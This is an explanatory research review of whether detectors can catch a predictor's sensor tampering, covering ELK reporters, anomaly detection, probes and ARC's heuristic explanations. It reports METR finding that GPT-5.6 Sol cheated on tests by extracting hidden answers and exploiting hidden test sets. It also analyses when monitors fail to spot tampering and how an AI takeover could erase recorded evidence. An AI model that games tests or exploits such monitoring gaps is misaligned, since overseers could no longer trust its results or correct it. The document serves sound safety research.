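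Engineers use subtler signals than a lamp. In one scheme that Anand and colleagues review, a filter scrambles the readings before they travel over the network and the receiver unscrambles them. The analysis assumes that the attacker doesn't know the filter. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, add small extra commands to a drone's controls. They measure the drone's response with sensors they assume are secure, and conclude that any other sensor is under attack if its reading falls outside the range consistent with that response. Their attacker knows the drone's dynamics, its usual control rule and the alarm threshold, but computes the fake readings from the usual commands without the extra ones. The method worked in simulations of attacks on satellite positioning and laser ranging. It needs secure sensors, known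 limits on the noise, and extra commands that affect what the suspect sensors measure.

### Pass marks in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

AI evaluations have already produced records in which real and faked successes look the same. METR (2026), which tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that June. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests.

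A pass mark is the same whether the model solved the task or cheated. Among passes, the total variation distance between the marks from honest and cheating runs is therefore 0, and a detector that reads only the mark cannot distinguish them. METR identified cheating attempts, so the tampering was not perfect against everything METR could observe. But any cheating attempt it missed would still count as a success.

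Even the cheating METR caught made its result very uncertain. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

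METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It added that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. An evaluator who sees a clean record would need other evidence to tell whether the model misbehaves less or has learned to hide it.

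### Whether to rely on more sensors

The Alignment Research Center gives several reasons to think well-protected sensors could be enough in practice, beyond the difficulty of hiding something as large as a rebellion. AI systems can help people design sensors and look for ways of fooling them. An AI that plans with an opaque predictor would then have to outwit all the other AI systems, not just unaided humans. Many of the most frightening plans also involve building another agent to do the tampering, and supervisors can watch for that step.

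Because reviewers can reject a plan over anything odd, they also don't have to work out what really happened. The inequality from the proof limits this advantage. Reviewers can catch most tampering without rejecting most honest plans only if tampering already looks different in the sensor readings. If TV is 0.02, a reviewer who wants to catch 99 per cent of tampering must also reject at least 97 per cent of honest plans.

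The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worries beyond wanting a method that holds up in the worst case. One is that the result depends on what the predictor has learned to treat as a sensor reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, then an AI that seizes control of the data centre can erase anything the cameras recorded. Every successful takeover would then count as undetectable tampering, however many cameras there were. ARC expects even deeper ambiguities.

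The Alignment Research Center is also uneasy about a world in which the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could and are held back only by the defenders' greater physical power. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance. Repeated improvements to the sensors might make the danger harder to notice, because the systems could work well for a long time and then fail suddenly and catastrophically. The center admits that part of this is a vague unease, which careful study of the actual risks might reduce.

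The case for sensors seems strongest where a plan can tamper with only a few of them and cannot alter the store that holds their readings. In the data-centre example, the plan can alter that store, so adding cameras that write to it would not restore the protection.

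## Why reading the predictor's input is a different problem

The predictor's input consists of the earlier sensor readings and the plan. The proof about observations doesn't cover a detector that reads all of this input, because the plan can still differ when tampering is perfect. The difficulty is that such a detector has to work out from the plan what happens to the diamond.

### How the input limits the internals

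Let z be the whole input and a(z) the activations that the predictor computes from it. The weights are fixed after training, so a(z) and the gradients of the forecast depend only on z. In Keenan and colleagues' set-up, the defender has both the trained weights and the input, and so can recompute every activation.

A detector that reads the activations raises an alarm with probability d(a(z)). This is just a number between 0 and 1 for each z, so the earlier inequality applies with z in place of x:

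detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV between honest and tampered inputs

If honest and tampered inputs have the same distribution, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0, and no detector that reads the predictor's internals can do better than chance. This is still true if the predictor draws random numbers as it runs, as long as they are unrelated to the tampering, for the same reason that a guard's varying alertness made no difference.

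Suppose a thief tosses a coin at home each evening to decide whether to rob the vault, and always leaves a perfect fake. Nothing in the earlier readings or the vault's plan depends on the coin. The predictor may well compute a 50 per cent chance of theft, but it computes the same chance every night, so its activations can't show which nights the thief comes.

Internal detection therefore works only if the input contains a trace of the tampering. In the vault, the trace is normally in the plan, because the plan causes the tampering. It could also be in the earlier readings, for instance if yesterday's video shows someone measuring the pedestal.

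Sanderink proves a similar limit for stock-picking models and doesn't claim that the basic impossibility is new. If the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same, no combination of scores computed from them beats chance. Sanderink gets around the limit by using outcomes. A monitor that compared the model's rankings with early returns reached an AUROC of 0.796. The equivalent in the vault is to open the door and examine the diamond, which happens too late to help choose a plan.

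The claim that no input test can work is strictly true only of tests that see the observations but not the plan. If the earlier readings and the plan together determine whether tampering happens, the same input can't lead to tampering in one case and not in another, so a perfect test exists. For example, it could check each input against a complete list of those that lead to tampering. But nobody can write that list, because nobody knows what all the commands would do or has the computing power to work it out.

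One of the Alignment Research Center's proposed toy worlds illustrates this. It uses the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules and a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. An agent injects gliders at the edge of a 100 by 100 grid, and a model predicts what two sensors will show. In the training examples, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed over both. Later, two separate gliders may hit the sensors with the same timing.

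The starting grid and the list of injected gliders determine which of these happens, but a person can't easily tell which by reading them. Running the rules forward takes a few million simple updates, which a laptop can do almost instantly. The vault is harder because nobody has a short list of rules for how its motors, light and thieves behave. The predictor had to learn their behavior from data, and a detector that reads only the plan would have to learn it too.

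### An example with forty bits

Suppose each input is 40 bits, and 20 of the positions form a hidden set. The number of 1s in the hidden set is even in honest inputs and odd in tampered ones. The inputs are otherwise random.

A test that reads 19 bits or fewer always misses at least one bit of the hidden set. Whatever the test reads, the missing bits are equally likely to make the total even or odd, so the bits it reads have the same distribution for honest and tampered inputs. Even a test that reads 39 bits does no better than chance if the bit it skips is in the hidden set. Yet the honest and tampered inputs never overlap, so their total variation distance is 1. If one unit in a network computes whether the hidden total is odd, that unit alone separates the two kinds of input perfectly.

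*Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* (Williamson, 2026) uses the same construction with a parity over all n bits. The two distributions match on any n − 1 bits, but the full parity distinguishes them perfectly. Cryptographers use such pairs to share secrets. If twenty people each hold one bit, and the secret is whether the bits' sum is even or odd, any nineteen of them can pool their bits and still learn nothing about the secret.

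The unit's output adds no information to the 40 bits, but it saves a reader from finding the right 20 positions among about 138 billion possible sets. Someone who suspected a parity rule could almost always find the hidden set by applying linear algebra to about fifty honest inputs. The main obstacle in this example is therefore knowing to look for a parity.

### Information and usable information

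Claude Shannon's mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y disappear when someone learns X. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that no calculation t can increase it:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The predictor's activations are computed from its input, so they can never hold more information about whether tampering occurs than the input does. But this measure of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power.

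Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited readers. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader can use. H(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves when it sees X, where the penalty is −log of the probability that the rule gave to the right answer. H(Y|∅) is the lowest penalty for a rule that sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

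I(X → Y) = H(Y|∅) − H(Y|X), using only rules in V

In the forty-bit example, suppose half of the inputs are tampered, so a reader who sees nothing has 1 bit of uncertainty. If V contains only rules that read at most 19 bits, none of them does better than guessing, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the same rules can also read the parity unit, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although Shannon's measure is 1 bit in both cases.

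Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a program that classifies ordinary text could extract almost no information about the topic from the encrypted version. Xu and colleagues say that decryption creates usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that a computed feature makes existing information more usable without creating any, and so doesn't violate the inequality. The disagreement seems to be only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's measure.

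*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned without any human games, from rules that are simple to describe. By Shannon's measure it seems to have gained little or no information, yet its weights let it play better than any person. A vault predictor's internals could be useful for the same reason. The predictor learned during training how vaults behave, and it applies that knowledge to a particular plan in each forecast. A simple detector may be able to use the result.

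The result still has to be in a form the detector can read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information about something but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear. If the network in the forty-bit example passes on all the bits without computing the parity, the parity is no easier to read from its activations than from its input.

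### When no fast test exists

Running the predictor and then a detector on its internals is itself a test on the input, and it is fast if both steps are fast. So if no fast test on the input can recognise tampering, no fast detector on the internals can either. The Alignment Research Center draws the same conclusion about interpretability, the attempt to understand what a network's internal computations mean. If no fast test exists, people can't build one, however well they understand the predictor.

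The center's closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, you pick a random smaller number a, raise it to the power n, and check whether dividing by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. The number itself determines whether it is prime, but someone who has only the Fermat test can't tell a prime from a Carmichael number.

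Suppose an AI searches for a number that passes the Fermat test and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among composites. It may well return a Carmichael number, much as the vault's search may return a tampering plan. Better tests can quickly tell Carmichael numbers from primes, but people lacked such tests until the 1970s, and the Alignment Research Center sees no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test.

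In cryptography, the gap between information and computation can be extreme. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) shows that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a standard measure of how different two quantum states are can be infinite for an observer with unlimited computing power and zero for a limited one.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies models in which an attacker has hidden a trigger that causes bad behaviour, and assumes that the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With limited computing power, defending a model is strictly easier than learning its function from examples, but defence is impossible if the class of functions is rich enough to allow obfuscation (rewriting a program to make its workings unreadable). Access to a model's internals therefore does not guarantee that a defender can detect what the model will do. This result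 concerns a deliberate attacker, though, and ordinary training may not hide anything so well.

### Why flagging unusual inputs fails

Since most developers can't label complex plans as honest or tampered, they may try an outlier detector, which learns from honest cases and flags anything unlike them. If the detector compares inputs directly, it may measure the wrong kind of difference.

In the forty-bit example, suppose the detector has 10,000 honest inputs and scores a new input by counting the bits that differ between it and the most similar honest input. The score is typically about 8, whether the new input is honest or tampered. An alarm for scores above 5 flags more than 99 per cent of both kinds, and an alarm for scores above 12 flags almost none of either. Thresholds in between flag practically equal shares of both. The detector fails because changing any one of the 20 hidden bits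 turns an honest input into a tampered one, and a one-bit change barely affects the score.

The vault adds another problem, because its trusted plans are simple enough for people to follow. Suppose they all lock doors and switch on lights. One new plan traps the thief in foam, using hundreds of commands that appear in none of the trusted plans. Another copies a trusted door-locking plan and adds three commands that lower a photograph in front of the lens. The foam plan differs from the trusted plans much more than the tampering plan does, so a threshold tight enough to flag the tampering plan will also flag the foam plan, along with nearly every other new plan.

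A better measure of similarity might help, such as one that gives extra weight to commands that move things near the camera. But choosing the weights requires knowing which commands matter, and the detector lacks that knowledge. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* lists the gap between trusted inputs and normal new ones as one factor that can affect how hard detection is. Detectors that read the internals also face this gap.

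Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes outliers in "how f handles" an input from inputs that are outliers "in some intrinsic sense". Here f is the model together with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. A model may process a strange input normally, or an innocent-looking one abnormally. For example, the foam plan could lead the model to forecast a diamond because the diamond is there, as in the trusted cases, while the photograph plan leads to the same forecast for a different reason.

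### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, rather than an alarm, to the predictor. The reporter would answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They describe two reporters that the same training could produce, both with access to the same input.

Their test case assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. Some variables represent the earlier video and the plan, some represent the future video, and the rest represent everything in between, from the voltage on a wire to the position of the diamond. The predictor fixes the earlier video and the plan at their known values, calculates the probabilities of everything else, and outputs those for the future video. If it predicts that the video will show the diamond because it expects a robber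 to tamper with the camera, the probabilities of the variables in between must reflect the tampering.

The direct translator reads those variables and converts them into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds where the diamond is and reports which description fits. If the diamond is in the robber's pack, it answers "no", even though the video shows a diamond on the pedestal.

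The human simulator takes only the earlier video, the plan and the forecast video from the predictor, and answers with what a person who saw all three would believe. In principle the plan can reveal tampering, but only if a person could follow it. If the person can't, only the videos are left, and when the tampering is perfect they look the same as in an honest case, so the simulator answers "yes".

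Neither reporter has any information beyond what the predictor's inputs contain. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter with unlimited time could read only those inputs and recalculate everything the predictor computed. The direct translator avoids this recalculation by reusing the predictor's calculations, while the human simulator replaces most of them with a model of a person.

The training examples are cases that people can follow completely, including clumsy attempts at tampering. Both reporters answer these correctly, so they score the same in training, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. If people sometimes label examples wrongly, the human simulator will score better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

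Since the reporters compute different things, a developer could try to favour the translator by penalising computation. The simulator has to run a human's whole model of the world to answer even one question, whereas the translator might only have to look up a few variables. But if the predictor's network is enormous, with 10¹³ variables for example, translation could take more computation than simulating a person.

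Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor calculates late. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer once the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator must wait until the predictor has calculated the rip, because the rip determines what a person will believe.

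This advantage can reverse. A robber might first tamper with the camera so that nobody could notice a theft, and only then decide whether to steal the diamond. The tampering settles what a person will believe before the robber settles the diamond's fate. A bad reporter can then answer "safe" early, using less of the predictor's computation than an honest one. Christiano and colleagues found no penalty that works in every case they could imagine, but they leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of training examples could make honest translation use less computation than the alternatives.

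## Internal signals that could still differ

Honest translation requires a predictor that works out, somewhere between its input and its forecast, whether the diamond will really be there. A toy predictor with three hidden units can show what a detector might then look for. It reads a plan and sets each unit to 0 or 1:

- d is 1 if the diamond will be on its pedestal.
- t₁ is 1 if the plan fakes the camera's picture.
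- t₂ is 1 if the plan fakes the reading of the pressure plate under the diamond.

It then forecasts whether each sensor will show a diamond:

camera = max(d, t₁)

plate = max(d, t₂)

| Case | Hidden units (d, t₁, t₂) | Forecast (camera, plate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Perfect tampering | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Open theft | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Failed tampering | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |

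The honest and perfectly tampered cases have the same forecast, so the total variation distance between their forecasts is 0. The distance between their hidden states is 1, and an alarm that rings whenever t₁ and t₂ are both 1 would separate them without error.

A real network may have billions of units, none of them labelled, so a detector has to find the difference without knowing what each unit represents. It can check whether the hidden state is unusual, whether the forecast was produced for an unusual reason, or whether the forecast depends on unusual weights. All three checks assume that the predictor's internals differ when the sensors have been tampered with. That is true here by construction, but a real predictor may have no units that differ in this way.

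### Hidden states

Detectors that compare a new case's activations with the typical trusted ones usually measure the gap by the Mahalanobis distance:

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the list of activations in the new case, μ is their average over the trusted set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. If the activations vary independently, the formula amounts to dividing each activation's difference from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

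Suppose noise gives each of the toy predictor's units a standard deviation of 0.1 around the trusted average of (1, 0, 0). The tampered state (0, 1, 1) is then ten standard deviations from the average in every unit, so its distance is √300, or about 17. A new honest case typically has a distance between 1 and 3.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters because some activations vary a lot for harmless reasons. Say a fourth unit tracks the brightness of the room, with a standard deviation of 2, and on one very sunny day it is 4 above its average. By ordinary distance, the sunny day is 4 from the trusted average and the tampered case is only 1.7, so the detector would flag the sunny day instead. The Mahalanobis distances are about 2 for the sunny day and 17 for the tampered case.

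This method becomes less sensitive as the network grows. In a network with 10,000 independent units, the squared distance of an honest case averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. Tampering that moves three units by ten standard deviations each adds 300, which is still noticeable. With a million units, the standard deviation is about 1,414, and the extra 300 is too small to notice.

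Σ is also hard to estimate. For a layer with 2,000 units, it has about two million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if any unit has the same value throughout the trusted set. Without the noise, for example, t₁ and t₂ would be 0 in every trusted case, and the formula would divide by zero. Keenan and colleagues, who ran Mahalanobis detectors as a comparison for their own method, used a standard correction called shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler, invertible one. They fitted a separate detector at each of eight layers of a language model and combined the scores.

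Other detectors replace the distance with a different measure of strangeness. For example, an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct trusted activations, and a large reconstruction error on a new case counts as suspicious. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests many combinations of internal features and scoring rules, and finds that some combinations separate the cases well on some tasks.

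A probe is a more specific tool, a small classifier that uses activations to predict one thing, such as whether the diamond is there. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Developers train a probe on cases where they already know the answer, so they need labels as well as activations.

The labels may not be enough to pick out the right unit. Suppose a probe reads d and also copies of the two forecasts, c for the camera and p for the plate. Its training cases are honest ones, where all three are 1 and the label is "yes", and open thefts, where all three are 0 and the label is "no". Nothing in these cases distinguishes d from c or p, so ordinary training that starts from zero weights gives each a weight of one third. In a perfectly tampered case, d is 0 but c and p are both 1, so the weighted sum is 2/3. With a threshold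 of one half, the probe wrongly outputs "yes".

Erik points out that developers may have examples of failed tampering and would certainly want to use them. Here, it helps to add training cases where a plan fakes only the camera or only the plate, with the answer "no". If the sum must be exactly 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", c and p must now have zero weight, and the probe reads d alone. But if the sum only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, the probe can still rely on c and p. The rule "yes if c + p is above 1.5", a very small version of the human simulator, also gets every training case right but is wrong about perfect tampering.

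### The reason for the forecast

A hidden state can be unusual even when the reason for the forecast is the usual one. Suppose a plan puts a fake picture in front of the camera and a fake weight on the plate, but leaves the diamond where it is. The hidden state is (1, 1, 1), at a Mahalanobis distance of about 14 from the trusted average. Yet the forecast would be the same if t₁ and t₂ were both 0, because d alone is enough to produce it. A detector that looked for the reason behind the forecast could let this case pass.

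The Alignment Research Center proposed something along these lines in 2022. The proposal starts from the fact that "the diamond appears to stay in the vault" is a very specific pattern, involving millions of pixels, several cameras whose views fit together, and an object that hardly changes from one frame to the next. Something about a predictor's weights must explain why it keeps forecasting this pattern on the trusted set.

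The center wants an explanation of this behavior in terms of the finished weights and the inputs, because the explanation that training made the predictor match reality would be the same for every forecast, tampered or not. In a simple predictor, the explanation might be that it treats objects as permanent. In one that simulates physics in detail, it might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. The center doesn't expect a proof that such a predictor keeps its diamonds in place, and hopes for something weaker.

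Given a new case, the detector checks whether the same explanation still applies. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation fails because the atoms in front of the lens have changed. The center argues that the explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances can't rearrange it, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave no visible change.

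#### The ε rule

A real predictor probably has many mechanisms that can make a diamond appear safe, and nobody knows which of them are bad. Tampering may be one of them even if the trusted set contains no tampering, since the predictor may still assign it a small probability there. The center's rule is designed to work without identifying the tampering mechanism.

In the simplest version, there are N separate mechanisms, and mechanism k accounts for a share pₖ of the pattern on the trusted set. The developer picks a number ε that is larger than the total share that could plausibly be due to bad mechanisms. A set S of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern:

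Σ pₖ over the mechanisms in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

A new case's score is the smallest fraction of its forecast that any plausibly good set explains. A low score raises the alarm.

For example, suppose there are four mechanisms with shares of 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and ε is 0.01. A plausibly good set must explain at least 0.99. Leaving out the fourth mechanism still gives 0.995, but leaving out any other gives at most 0.985. So there are exactly two plausibly good sets, one with all four mechanisms and one with the first three.

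A case scores 1 if it rests entirely on the second mechanism, which both sets include, and 0 if it rests entirely on the fourth, which one of the sets leaves out. If the forecast is 60 per cent due to the first mechanism and 40 per cent due to the fourth, the score is 0.6. The rule flags the fourth mechanism whether it is tampering or a guard who chases thieves away on rare occasions.

The reason for taking the minimum is that it gives a guarantee. If bad mechanisms really account for no more than ε, then the set of all good mechanisms explains at least 1 − ε and is itself plausibly good. That set explains nothing about a forecast that rests on tampering, so the minimum is 0 and the alarm rings. The guarantee costs false alarms, which depend on ε. Assuming that each trusted case rests on a single mechanism, the four shares give:

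| ε | Mechanisms that a plausibly good set can leave out | Trusted cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | none | 0% |
| 0.01 | the fourth | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | the third and fourth | 2% |
| 0.1 | the second, third and fourth | 10% |

If the fourth mechanism is tampering, an ε of 0.004 misses it. More generally, ε has to be at least as large as the share of tampering but smaller than the share of every honest mechanism the owner wants to use. If tampering has a larger share than the rarest of those honest mechanisms, no value of ε works.

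The center gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion and the pattern comes from a billion equally important mechanisms. A plausibly good set can leave out any one of them, so the rule would flag every honest case that depends on only one. The center considers such false alarms mild and manageable. Its remedies are a smaller ε, or an AI whose plans rely on each mechanism about as often as the trusted cases do. But a smaller ε requires a trusted set with less tampering. With a thousand equally common mechanisms, ε would have to be below 0.001, and so would the share of trusted cases that involve tampering.

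The rule also depends on what counts as a mechanism. Suppose a set could include "the lock stops the thief, except on the night of 4 March". Leaving out one night barely weakens the explanation, so for any case, some plausibly good set would exclude it, and the rule would flag everything. The center says that choosing mechanisms must be like picking terms from a sum, with no freedom to pick individual cases. Real explanations won't divide neatly into separate parts. The center says it is optimistic about its extension to more general explanations, but that many subtleties remain to be worked out.

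#### What counts as an explanation

The largest gap is that nobody has an adequate formal definition of "explanation", as the center said when it published the proposal. Erik writes that "anomalous mechanism" also has no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

The center's main candidate is the heuristic argument, which makes an estimate by treating quantities as unrelated until someone supplies a reason to think otherwise. For the toy predictor, suppose that 90 per cent of cases in the trusted set are honest and the rest are open thefts. The camera then shows a diamond 90 per cent of the time, and so does the plate. If they were unrelated, both would show one in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases, but both do in 90 per cent. The extra nine points arise because both forecasts depend on d. When a plan fakes both sensors, they still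 agree, but d no longer explains why.

Another candidate is causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method for testing a proposed explanation of a network's behaviour. It replaces activations that should not matter if the explanation is correct with activations from other inputs, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way.

The center has recently worked on the more basic problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on examples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. If a single unit outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, and that input follows the standard bell curve, a formula gives the exact average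 output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An average over 100 random draws is typically off by about 0.06.

Wu and colleagues extend this to whole networks. Starting from the means and covariances of the inputs, they calculate those of each layer in turn until they reach the output. For more accuracy, they also track higher-order statistics that measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, their method outperformed sampling over a very wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

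These networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing. The method also estimates an average over many inputs, whereas the ε rule has to divide a single forecast among its mechanisms. The result therefore seems to be a step towards explanations, but it is still some distance from a tampering detector.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and says it is mostly on hold. The researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic. He adds that "mechanistic" has no clear definition either. ARC describes its current task as outperforming random sampling, and it has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

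Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says that using the causes of a pattern to judge new cases has had little attention recently because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. He thinks good explanations very likely exist for whatever networks do, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than finding the behaviour itself through training.

### Shared dependence on weights

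Keenan and colleagues avoid the need for an explanation by checking whether a new forecast depends on the same weights as the trusted ones. Small random changes to the weights should disturb two forecasts together if they come from the same mechanism, but may damage only one if they come from different mechanisms.

The method first needs to measure damage, which it does with a loss, a number that rises as a model's output gets further from a target. Nobody knows the right answer for a new case, so the target is the model's own original output, and the loss shows how far a change in the weights has moved the output from it.

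The detector then changes the weights in many small steps. Each step combines random noise, a pull towards weights that do well on trusted cases, and a pull back towards the original weights. In tests on image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250. At each step they recorded the loss on every new case and on every case in a trusted reference set, separate from the trusted cases that guided the steps.

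Each case now has a list of losses, one for each version of the weights. Let ℓ(x) be the list for the new case x and ℓ(z) the list for a trusted case z. The basic score is

score(x) = average over trusted cases z of corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x))

where corr is the ordinary correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A low score raises the alarm. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because losses on anomalous cases tend to swing more widely, which can dominate the covariance. For image classifiers, they get better results by averaging within each class of trusted images and taking the highest average, since an ordinary picture of a cat only has to behave like other pictures of cats.

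In the toy predictor, put a weight on each connection, with a value of 1 after training:

camera = max(u₁d, v₁t₁)

plate = max(u₂d, v₂t₂)

The model forecasts (u₁, u₂) in an honest case and (v₁, v₂) in a tampered one. If the loss is the squared change in the forecast from (1, 1), the honest loss is (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)² and the tampered loss is (v₁ − 1)² + (v₂ − 1)². When the weights u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ vary independently, the correlation between these losses is 0. Two honest cases have identical losses, so their correlation is 1.

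Real mechanisms will share some weights. A predictor might use the same part of its network to draw the diamond's picture whether the light comes from a real diamond or a photograph. If half of the variation in each loss comes from shared weights that affect both losses equally, and half from separate weights, the correlation between honest and tampered cases is 0.5. If 95 per cent is shared, the correlation is 0.95, and noise in the estimates could easily hide the difference. The method therefore needs tampered forecasts to depend substantially on weights that trusted forecasts use little.

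#### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They call a direction sharp if changing a network's weights along it quickly raises the loss on trusted cases. In flat directions, the weights can change a good deal with little effect on trusted cases. The toy predictor's u₁ and u₂ are sharp, while v₁ and v₂ are completely flat because trusted forecasts don't depend on them.

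Let λᵢ be the curvature of the trusted loss in direction i, so that a large λᵢ means a sharp direction. Let gᵢ and hᵢ be the rates at which the losses on z and x change as the weights move that way. To a first approximation,

cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)) ≈ Σ gᵢhᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where β and γ set the strength of the pulls towards good performance on trusted cases and towards the original weights. If g is zero in every flat direction and h is zero in every sharp one, each term in the sum contains a zero, and the covariance vanishes.

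One argument is that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because using sharp ones would interfere with normal performance and ordinary testing would probably expose it. The main example is a backdoor, a planted trigger for a particular behaviour.

In practice, the gradients (the lists of rates g and h) spread over both kinds of direction, so the separation is less clean. Keenan and colleagues therefore derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with anomalous ones. A measures how much larger the anomalous gradients are than the clean ones when flat directions are given more weight. Detection can succeed despite considerable overlap if either R or A is large enough.

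They checked this on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights and a planted backdoor. It took 208 directions to capture 90 per cent of the squared gradient for clean cases and 1,605 for triggered ones. R²A was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly.

The derivation treats the trained weights as the bottom of a simple bowl, curved in every direction, but real neural networks are not like that. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, offer the derivation as geometric intuition, and say that larger models may behave differently.

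It is also less convincing for the vault than for a backdoor, which someone plants deliberately. The vault predictor may learn about tampering from the same videos it learns about light, lenses and moving objects from, and use the same weights for all of them. The toy predictor has flat directions because its tampering units are off in every trusted case and have their own connections. A predictor that uses one general model of optics for both photographs and diamonds might have much less separation.

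#### What the method needs

The detector needs access to the weights, a way to compute gradients, and a set of trusted cases in which both the outputs and the mechanisms behind them are normal. If the camera was secretly faked in a trusted case, the detector would learn that faking is normal, even though the forecast for that case was correct. The detector doesn't need labelled examples of tampering. It also doesn't compare activations, so making tampered activations look normal won't necessarily defeat it.

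This method is slow because the model must process every case again for each version of the weights. For a language model with two billion weights, Keenan and colleagues report about 12 seconds per case on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations once. At that rate, checking a million candidate plans would take about 139 days. They suggest using a fast activation detector first, with a threshold low enough to catch most tampering, and sending only the cases it flags to the slower method. The slower method would then never check any tampering that the activation detector missed.

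## What the predictor must be like for its internals to differ

No combination of fast and slow detectors helps if the predictor handles honest and tampered plans in the same way. A detector that reads the internals needs all of the following:

- The input contains some trace of the tampering, because the internals depend on nothing else.
- The predictor uses that trace, so that its computation differs between honest and tampered plans.
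- A detector with a realistic amount of computing power can read the difference.
- Training has not put pressure on the internals to look normal, since that could remove or disguise the difference.

The plan usually supplies the trace, but it is much less certain that the predictor turns it into something a detector can read.

### The argument that the predictor must know

Christiano and colleagues give an intuitive argument that the predictor must use the trace. Once someone has tampered with the camera, the video no longer shows what is happening in the room. A predictor that missed the tampering would still forecast video of the real room, and would be wrong. So if the forecast is right, the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering.

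This argument is strong when honest and tampered readings match only in how often each reading occurs. Suppose every plan has thousands of commands, a few of which set the vault's lamp, and half of the plans set it to bright and half to dim. A tampering plan also puts a photograph in front of the lens, and half of the photographs are bright. Honest and tampered videos are then bright equally often, so a guard who sees only the videos can't tell them apart. But the correct forecast for a particular plan is the photograph's brightness if there is a photograph, and the lamp's brightness otherwise. A predictor that always went by the lamp would be wrong about half of the tampering plans, so an accurate predictor has to take the photograph into account.

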